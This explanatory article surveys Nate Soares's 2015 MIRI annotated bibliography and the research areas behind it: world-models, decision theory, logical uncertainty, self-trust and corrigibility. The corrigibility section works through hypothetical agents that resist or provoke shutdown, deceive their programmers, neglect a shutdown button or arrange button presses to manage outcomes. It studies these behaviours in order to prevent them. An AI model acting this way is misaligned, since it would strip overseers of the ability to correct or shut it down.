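# Nate Soares's 2015 Annotated Bibliography for MIRI's Technical Agenda

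## What the bibliography is and how it is arranged

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: An Annotated Bibliography* is a reading list on how to make very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Nate Soares wrote it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it on 5 February 2015. It is about eight pages long and covers research up to January of that year. Each work has a note explaining its purpose. Soares sorted the works into six areas: realistic world-models, idealized decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning.

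MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 and formerly called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It studies the danger AI might pose to human survival. In 2015 its main work was theoretical research, which Soares describes in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* as much closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering. In recent years it has turned mostly to policy and public communication. Soares was a MIRI researcher in 2015 and is now its president.

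The bibliography grew out of a worry about machines far more capable than people, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, along with a research programme. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent system as one that is "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so they argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to stop it, even if it were not malicious or hungry for power. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

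### The eight papers

The bibliography came last in a set of eight papers. The first in the set is the technical agenda, the 2014 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein that contains the argument above. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it on 23 December. The agenda introduces the six research areas, states open problems in each and gives reasons for working on them. Then come six supporting papers, one for each area:

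- *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, by Soares, asks how an agent can learn about a world that it is itself part of, and have goals that refer to things in that world.
- *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, asks which available action is best, given full knowledge of the agent, its environment and the preferences it should serve.
- *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, by the same two, deals with uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Such uncertainty arises because every real reasoner has limited power to deduce.
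- *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner, including the reasoner's own successors.
- *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, is about an agent's disposition to cooperate when its programmers try to correct it or shut it down.
- *The Value Learning Problem*, by Soares, considers how a system could learn what to value, which would spare its programmers from writing its goals in directly.

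Soares wrote three of the eight papers alone, including the bibliography, and co-wrote the other five. The choice of areas therefore reflects the judgement of a very small group.

The bibliography follows the same order as the packet, which is arranged for exposition rather than by when the papers seem to have been finished. In MIRI's list of publications, *Corrigibility* is technical report 2014–6, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is 2014–7, and the agenda itself is 2014–8. The other four supporting papers are 2015–1 to 2015–4, and the bibliography is 2015–5. If the numbers track completion, MIRI had a paper on correcting and shutting down machines before it had a written agenda, and then placed that paper fifth among the six supporting papers.

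The titles can be confusing because MIRI renamed the agenda but not the bibliography. The agenda first appeared under the same main title as the bibliography, with the subtitle *A Technical Research Agenda*. Soares and Fallenstein's later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, came out in a Springer book in 2017. By "agent foundations" MIRI means basic concepts and theory that engineers could later use to build systems that are dependably beneficial. The revision also changed some of the contents. For example, the section on value learning became "Value Specification", and the introduction gained a passage headed "Why These Problems?". MIRI's web page for the whole packet has the same title as the revised agenda, and lists the agenda at the top under its new name and the bibliography at the bottom under its original one.

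In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI with an attached document on research priorities. Soares said this document cited the seven other papers in the set but not the bibliography. The omission means little, because the letter came out some weeks before the bibliography. When asked whether the wider AI community had taken an interest, Soares said it was too early to guess how the papers would affect academic research, but that recent progress looked promising.

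### An order for learning

According to the abstract MIRI published with the release, Soares put the references within each area "in an order amenable to learning the topic". This is closer to a syllabus than to the author or date order of most bibliographies, and a reader who starts at the top of an area should meet each idea before the works that depend on it.

Soares built *A Guide to MIRI's Research* around the same areas, and its order can be far from chronological. For realistic world-models, he begins with the 2015 supporting paper, later lists Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper, and after that a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In decision theory, Wei Dai's post introducing an approach that MIRI went on to develop at length comes last. Soares classes it with a few other posts as "of historical interest", since *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* contains nearly all of their content.

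This saves the student a great deal of time. But Soares meant people to read the supporting papers before the bibliography, so they would meet each problem first in MIRI's formulation and only then in the work of the people who had raised it earlier. That order is sensible for someone who already wants to work on MIRI's problems, but less so for someone still deciding whether these are the right problems.

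Soares writes in the abstract that the six areas are "by no means the only six topics relevant to the study of alignment". The agenda omits program verification, for example, because many researchers were already working on it.

Three years earlier, MIRI had published a very different list, the *AI Risk Bibliography 2012*, compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the organisation. A forum draft, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, lists some eighty works in chronological order, from Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the machines" of 1863 to papers that were still forthcoming in 2012. With some exceptions among the oldest sources, a work qualified if it contained an extended analysis of AI risk, whether of how likely the danger was or of what to do about it. The varied entries include Bill Joy's article in *Wired*, Ray Kurzweil on the perils of new technology, the judge Richard Posner on catastrophes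 and David Chalmers on the singularity. The draft has no notes on individual works and no division by subject.

Under Muehlhauser's rule, a work had to discuss the danger from AI to be included in the 2012 list. The 2014 agenda relies on many works that have nothing to do with that danger, such as Haim Gaifman's 1964 paper on assigning probabilities to sentences of logic, which bears on one of the agenda's technical problems. Between the two lists, MIRI had moved from collecting arguments that there was a problem to collecting tools for working on particular parts of it. The bibliography, with its six technical headings, belongs to the later effort.

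Soares wrote the bibliography for people who already had the necessary background and wanted to know which papers to read next, and in what order, to reach the edge of current research. Beginners had the research guide, which Soares revised at the same time to match the agenda. The guide is addressed to students who might want to join MIRI and to professionals from other fields. It begins with textbooks on set theory, computability and logic, and probability before it reaches MIRI's own topics. Soares tells readers to learn the basics, then pick one area that interests them and study it in depth, switching if it doesn't hold their attention. Seasoned mathematicians and AI professionals can skip the guide and go straight to the papers.

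The guide is useful evidence of what Soares thought people should read, but MIRI has lightly updated it since 2015. A note from 2016 points to a second agenda, on machine learning, and a note from 2019 refers newcomers elsewhere for an introduction.

### Six areas, three challenges

The six areas are meant to address three challenges that Soares and Fallenstein say people must meet if smarter-than-human machines are to turn out well. People must work out how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, and they must specify goals that are in fact beneficial. Since the first version will certainly contain mistakes, they must also design the agent to help its programmers fix them, or at least not get in their way.

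Four of the areas belong to the challenge of reliability: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Corrigibility belongs to the challenge of tolerating error, and value learning to the challenge of specifying goals. The agenda has about six pages on reliability and about two on the other two challenges combined.

Soares and Fallenstein give reliability more attention because it raised the largest number of questions that researchers could start on straight away, not because they rank it as more important. They call a solution to value learning "vital" and say that a reliable agent with bad goals is no use to anyone. Still, a student who worked through the six areas in order would spend a long time on the theory of reasoning before reaching anything about human values.

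Three more terms recur throughout this literature. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. In symbols, for an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose that one action leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0, and another leads for certain to an outcome worth 4. The first has an expected utility of 5 and the second of 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble. The idea has a firm mathematical basis. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as though it were maximising expected utility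 for some utility function. Soares notes that some people expect researchers to have to give this framework up before they can build reliable agents, but considers it the most expressive one available.

The third term is the embedded agent, which is part of the environment it reasons about and runs as one of that environment's own processes. The usual textbook agent stands outside its world, like a chess player over a board, and only observations and moves pass between the two. Any real machine is embedded, since its memory chips are physical objects that other physical objects can damage or alter. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey from MIRI, describes some of the consequences. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change and can work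 against each other.

The formula above leaves much unspecified for an embedded agent. It doesn't specify which worlds the probabilities range over, and every one of those worlds has to contain the agent. This is the problem of realistic world-models. Decision theory has to explain what "given that action" means if the agent is a deterministic program that will in fact take only one action. Logical uncertainty matters because even an agent that knows exactly how its world works may lack the time to deduce what will happen next. Vingean reflection is needed because an agent that plans to build a smarter successor cannot list the successor's actions in advance. The last two areas concern the utility function itself. Value learning covers how the agent could come to have a good utility function, and corrigibility covers how to keep the agent from defending a bad one when its programmers want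 to change it.

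## Reading on world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty

### World-models

In the research guide, Soares introduces this area with a game. Someone writes a program called "the universe" but leaves one function undefined. You supply the missing function, which is your agent, and the program runs. The aim is to score the agent on how well it learns what the universe program is. Scoring is hard because the agent is part of the program it is trying to learn.

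After his own supporting paper, Soares recommends an introduction by Alex Altair to Solomonoff induction, which solves an easier version of the game. Ray Solomonoff's version, from 1964, puts the agent outside the universe. The environment prints one binary digit per turn, and the agent has to predict the next. As Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, every environment that a computer program could produce counts as possible. Before seeing any digits, the agent gives each program *M* a weight that depends on ⟨*M*⟩, its length in bits:

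weight of *M* = 2^(−⟨*M*⟩)

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before seeing evidence. The simplicity prior makes Ockham's razor precise by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. There are exponentially more long programs than short ones, so any particular long program can have only a tiny share of the total weight.

As digits arrive, the agent discards every program that got one wrong and predicts according to the weight of those that remain. Suppose it has seen 010101 and only two programs still fit: a 10-bit program that alternates forever, and so would print 0 next, and a 20-bit program that prints only 1s after the sixth digit. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the agent gives 0 a probability of about 99.9%. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge on the true probabilities for any source that a computer could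 simulate. No real computer can carry out the whole procedure, but it defines ideal prediction.

Marcus Hutter extended the problem to agents that act and receive rewards. Shane Legg and Hutter then turned it into a measure of intelligence:

LH(*A*) = Σ 2^(−⟨*M*⟩) × R_*M*(*A*)

R_*M*(*A*) is the total reward that agent *A* collects in environment *M*, and the sum runs over the environments in which that total always lies between 0 and 1. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, and simple environments count most. Hutter's AIXI shows how to get a high score. It is an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a search over possible sequences of actions.

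Neither definition works for an embedded agent. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds by being larger than its environment, since it contains every possible program, including the true one. Limiting it to programs that take at most a million steps per turn doesn't help. Running all of them takes the predictor more than a million steps, so no program on its list can simulate a world that contains it, and it would assign zero probability to its own existence. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a later introduction to the subject, makes a related point about AIXI. Its complaint is that AIXI assumes the true world is among its hypotheses, which an embedded agent can't count on, rather than that nobody can run AIXI.

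Soares illustrates the problem with the Legg-Hutter measure using a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize in the normal way, or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a lot of computation, which heats the agent's hardware, and the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects that the agent is too hot. So the right choice depends on how much heat the agent's thinking produces. The measure can't represent this game, because agents in its environments affect the world only through their actions.

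Soares calls the problem of learning about a world from inside it "naturalized induction", and recommends Rob Bensinger's series of posts on it. A solution would specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to weight those worlds by simplicity and how to score the agent. The list of worlds must also include the real one, without assuming that present-day physics is correct. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent embedded in space and time in 2012, but Soares thinks their work does little to clarify the problem. Their formula requires a probability distribution that already captures our beliefs about the environment, and finding that distribution is much of the difficulty.

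The Legg-Hutter measure has another fault, which would remain even if the agent were separate from its world. It scores agents on what they observe, but people care about what actually happens. If the reward depended on smiling faces appearing in a video feed, a very capable agent could earn it by keeping a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera.

A better measure would depend on the world itself, but then someone has to find the goal inside the agent's model of the world. Soares uses a deliberately simple goal, making as much diamond as possible. He defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent's model is a computer program, part of it may correspond to carbon atoms, but that part isn't labeled. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a goal or model refers to.

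Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper examines what happens when an agent's model changes. In Soares's version, the agent starts with a model of physics in which atoms are the basic units, so its programmers can write a carbon recogniser directly. Later the agent builds a better model, in which atoms consist of protons and neutrons. The recogniser finds no carbon in the new model, and the agent may start searching for hidden "true carbon". A chemist would immediately identify carbon as whatever has six protons. Programmers could add that rule in advance because they already know about protons, but a very capable agent might discover physics that nobody knows yet.

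Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a later approach to naturalized induction, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. It builds on a theory of learning in which the agent uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, which suits an agent too small to model its whole world. Kosoy discusses how it helps with naturalized induction in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

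### Decision theory

The guide's example here is a few lines of code. A universe program contains an agent with three actions, One, Two and Three, which lead to low, medium and high outcomes respectively. The agent wants the high outcome but wrongly believes that Two leads to it, so it outputs Two and gets the medium outcome. Three would have been better, but the agent is a fixed program that always outputs Two, so it isn't obvious what "if it had output Three" means.

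Soares recommends starting with the supporting paper, or with a series of blog posts for readers who find it too fast. In that paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein make much of their case with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Here the players are exact copies of one deterministic program, and both know it. Each cares only about its own payoff:

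| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, judges an action by what it causes. Neither player's move can physically affect the other's, so the theory holds the copy's move fixed while it compares the agent's options. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates:

- Cooperating is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*.
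- Defecting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each.

Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Identical programs produce identical outputs, so payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. The agent can get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and even a selfish agent should prefer 2. The copy does not have to be perfect. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher average when the match rate is above 75%.

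Evidential decision theory, the main rival to the causal theory, also favours cooperation here, because it judges an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. Soares and Fallenstein reject it because it can be exploited. In one case, an agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The evidential agent pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't change whether there is a scandal, and since scandals are rare, the researcher can nearly always collect.

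Soares and Fallenstein think a capable machine would only partly repair its own decision theory. A causal agent that expects someone to copy it would rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, since the change would cause both to cooperate. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no benefit in changing, because rewriting itself can't affect the copy. Someone with an old version of its code could therefore still exploit it.

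Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, makes two changes. First, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, by asking which is best overall before taking its actual observations into account. Second, it treats its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a copy or someone else's prediction. Suppose a blackmailer will make a threat only if sure that the agent will pay. The best policy is to refuse, so the agent would refuse even after receiving a threat, and a blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to make one.

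One formal version of the theory goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and policy, it looks for a proof that the universe produces this outcome if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds one. No computer could check in general whether the proofs exist, but Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical algorithm.

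Even as a definition it has a serious flaw, because in logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose the payoffs for Low, Medium and High are 1, 2 and 3, and a program always outputs Low. One can prove that the program never outputs Medium, so one can also prove that if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3. The search may then wrongly identify Medium as the best choice. Researchers call these spurious proofs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen found a way to avoid them when an agent analyses its own choice: the agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. If its logic is consistent, no such proof can exist. Soares calls this "somewhat unsatisfactory", and it doesn't help the agent judge simpler programs, such as the one that always outputs Low.

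Another worry, illustrated by a game from Vladimir Slepnev, is that better predictions can leave an agent with less money. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to no more than 10. A person who knows that the other player is an updateless agent with perfect foresight can safely write 9, because the agent will foresee this and write 1.

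Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory, a related approach. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Functional Decision Theory"*, an agent should think of its choice as the result of a mathematical calculation and ask which result would turn out best.

Many philosophers still defend the causal theory. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Wolfgang Schwarz, is a detailed reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a journal. Causal theorists have long accepted that irrational agents sometimes end up better off, and they count the prisoner's dilemma against a copy as such a case. Schwarz thinks the functional theory is plainly wrong about blackmail. Suppose that paying a blackmailer one dollar would save you from ruin, and that you will never face such a threat again. Under the functional theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less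 likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid the threat.

Schwarz also doubts that functional agents do better. If two agents face the same threat, the causal one fares better, because it pays the dollar. The functional agent's advantage is that it receives fewer threats, and the size of that advantage depends on its surroundings. An engineer who wants machines to cooperate could also keep the causal theory and change what the machines value. If each copy in the table valued the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 4 or 3 and defecting 3 or 2, so a causal agent would cooperate too.

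Much of this disagreement is about which question decision theory should answer. Schwarz mainly asks what an agent should do in its situation, while Soares and Fallenstein ask what kind of agent to build. Their case is fairly strong on the second question, at least where others can read or predict a machine's code. Changing the machine's goals instead also has a serious drawback if its designers chose those goals for other reasons. But Schwarz's more basic objection is that the functional theory requires agents to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and nobody has a good account of how to reason from such an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.

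One of the area's clearest results avoids this dispute. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this design is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect.

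FairBot, one of the programs that Barasz and colleagues studied, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different languages. This isn't obvious, since each one's choice depends on the other's, but it can be proved with Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. However, it does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

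A causal theorist can accept these results because the opponent reads the code, so the choice of program affects the opponent's move. The main limitation is the artificial setting, in which the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need impractically long computations. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Researchers still use FairBot as an example. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the FairBot result to show that cooperation between programs can be stable.

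### Logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein thought a better theory of logical uncertainty might also help with impossible suppositions. The research guide introduces the subject with a box that has one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, an elaborate machine carries a ball from the first chute to one of the other two. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain about the world, while someone who knows exactly how the machine works but can't deduce in time where the ball will emerge is logically uncertain.

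Standard probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

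After MIRI's supporting paper, Soares lists four works that assign probabilities to sentences of logic. Haim Gaifman's 1964 paper covers uncertainty about which mathematical structure a set of axioms describes, but assumes that a reasoner who knows the structure knows everything true in it. Soares recommends it for historical context and for showing where the difficulties lie. Hutter and colleagues (2013) worked out what a reasoner could do with infinite computing power. Their probabilities have many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program can even approximate them.

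A program can approximate Demski's own 2012 prior by refining its probabilities over time. MIRI followed this approach because improving such a prior is much like reasoning under logical uncertainty. Paul Christiano's paper, the last of the four, discusses some practical questions and lists open problems. Christiano also proposed relaxing the rule about implication until the reasoner has proved that one statement implies the other. But this doesn't specify what probabilities to assign before the proof, when the reasoner may already have good grounds to suspect a connection. Mathematicians are often in this position. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, but they couldn't use probability theory to work out how much more.

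Their own solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change each day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

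This condition implies that every price eventually settles. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents per cycle while risking less than a dollar. Similar arguments show that the settled prices are logically consistent, and that a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π if it has no efficient way to predict the digits. It also learns many patterns well before deduction confirms them, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

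Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition. For any trader, they can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. They combine more and more traders into one large trader as the days pass, and set each day's prices so that none of the combined traders can exploit the market in the long run.

"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. The algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. That is good evidence that the condition it satisfies captures something important about reasoning. But many of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm can take a very long time to meet them. It is also far too inefficient to use, and it has no method for deciding which questions to work on. One further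 property, becoming certain of a general law after checking every instance, cannot be combined with some of the others.

Logical induction also bears on world-models and decision theory. Soares had suggested that a logically uncertain version of Solomonoff induction might work for embedded agents, and a logical inductor given unlimited time does better than Solomonoff's prior in a precise sense. However, this doesn't settle which worlds contain a given agent, or how to find diamonds in a model of a world. Decision theory needs sensible answers about what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the case as "interesting but unclear" when they consider whether their method provides such answers.

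## Reading on self-modification, accepting correction and learning values

### Vingean reflection

A logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs, but an agent that rewrites its code or builds a more capable successor needs to trust actions it can't foresee, which are harder to check. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the supporting paper explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

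People already trust some systems in this way. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was looking for winning moves and was good at finding them. In the technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein expect this to be much harder for more general systems. They suggest that today's verification methods might show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be far more difficult.

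MIRI began with agents that rely on formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein didn't expect real machines to prove all their beliefs, but engineers already use formal logic where failure would be very serious, as in autopilot software. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when such an agent could safely replace itself. A property "tiles" if each version of the agent passes it on to the next, the way tiles repeat across a floor.

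They ran into a problem that *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates with a simple agent design. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests another action and gives a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that this action is at least as good as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action.

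Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design, which also checks proofs in *T*. The agent can already prove that the successor's default action is good enough. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that comes with a valid proof.
2. In the second case, *T* proves that the action is at least as good as the default.
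3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So the successor's action will be at least as good as its default, and building the successor is safe.

The agent can't justify step 3. It accepts only proofs in *T*, so it would have to prove in *T* that *T* is reliable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it proves φ. If *T* could prove its own reliability in general, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and would therefore prove 0 = 1.

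Limiting step 3 to statements about the successor's actions doesn't help. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst thing the successor could do. An agent that reasons this way can't approve even an obviously safe successor that uses the same proof system.

One partial solution is a stack of theories. *T*₀ is ordinary set theory, *T*₁ adds the assumption that *T*₀ is reliable, *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, but the seventh successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next reliable, so the chain of successors never has to end. However, the proofs cover only statements that a computer could check up to any given moment,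 such as "the AI never destroys the world".

Adding an axiom that *T* is reliable makes *T* inconsistent, and can also lead to very bad decisions. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't trust its successor, so it presses the button itself. The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes the same trade-off, in which the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

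The problem also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine can't prove a new machine reliable if both use the same theory. Proofs are still useful when a program isn't trying to replace its own proof checker. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each change. Löb's theorem doesn't stop people from trusting the checker in such a system.

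A more recent approach replaces proofs with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless agents and assume that an agent's rewards depend on its behaviour and not on its code. Any plan that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

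This agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self that it can't predict. Demski and colleagues therefore also consider a second agent, which decides about one situation at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button on two occasions, receiving $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. Their first theorem about the second agent assumes that it never fails in this way. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones.

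Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a probabilistic system to get around Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox arises in that system too, in almost the same form.

### Corrigibility

An agent that reliably passes on its goals will also pass on any mistakes in them. It also has a reason to protect those mistakes, since its present goals are usually easier to achieve if its future self keeps pursuing them. Learning that its programmers had meant to give it different goals wouldn't remove that reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask how to build an agent that has no such motive. They set out four requirements:

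- The agent should at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help.
- It must not manipulate or deceive them.
- It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents that it creates.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deception and resistance would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

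"Corrigibility" studies the shutdown problem, a small version of the problem of making an agent accept correction. Programmers have written a utility function for normal operation, *U*_N, which may contain mistakes, and another for shutting down safely, *U*_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues *U*_N.

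The simplest combination uses *U*_N if nobody presses the button and *U*_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 during normal operation, the agent can lower that chance to 10% by resisting, or raise it to 90% by provoking its programmers. Its expected utility depends on how much shutdown is worth:

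| Value of shutdown | Do neither | Resist | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent resists shutdown if shutdown is worth 4, but if it is worth 20, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent has reason to resist shutdown when its value is low enough and to provoke it when its value is high enough.

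Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adds a correction to make the two cases equally good:

*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button
*U* = *U*_S + θ if somebody does
θ = E(*U*_N | no press) − E(*U*_S | press)

E is the expected value given the action the agent is considering. In the example, θ is 10 − 4 = 6, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. The agent then has no reason to give up any value to affect the chance of a button press.

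The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button lowers utility by 0.1, the agent gets 10 by letting it break and 9.9 by looking after it. For the same reason, it won't give up utility to build the button into a successor. Indifference falls well short of the four requirements because it removes the agent's motive to resist but doesn't give it a motive to help.

The correction also has a less obvious fault. It makes the expected utility of any action equal E(*U*_N | no press), so the agent cares only about how things go when nobody presses the button. Suppose it runs a project with equal chances of success, worth 10, and failure, worth 0. If the button press is independent of the outcome, the project is worth 5 on average. But if the agent can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the average without a press rises to 10. The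 agent gains by arranging this, although the project succeeds no more often than before. Decision theorists call this "managing the news".

The method also assumes that someone has already written a good *U*_S, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic because safe shutdown is hard to define. The article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, sets that difficulty aside and covers only how to make an AI switch between two utility functions at the press of a button. The AI must have an incentive to keep the switch even if it can modify itself, but no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The article lists even this narrower task as an open problem.

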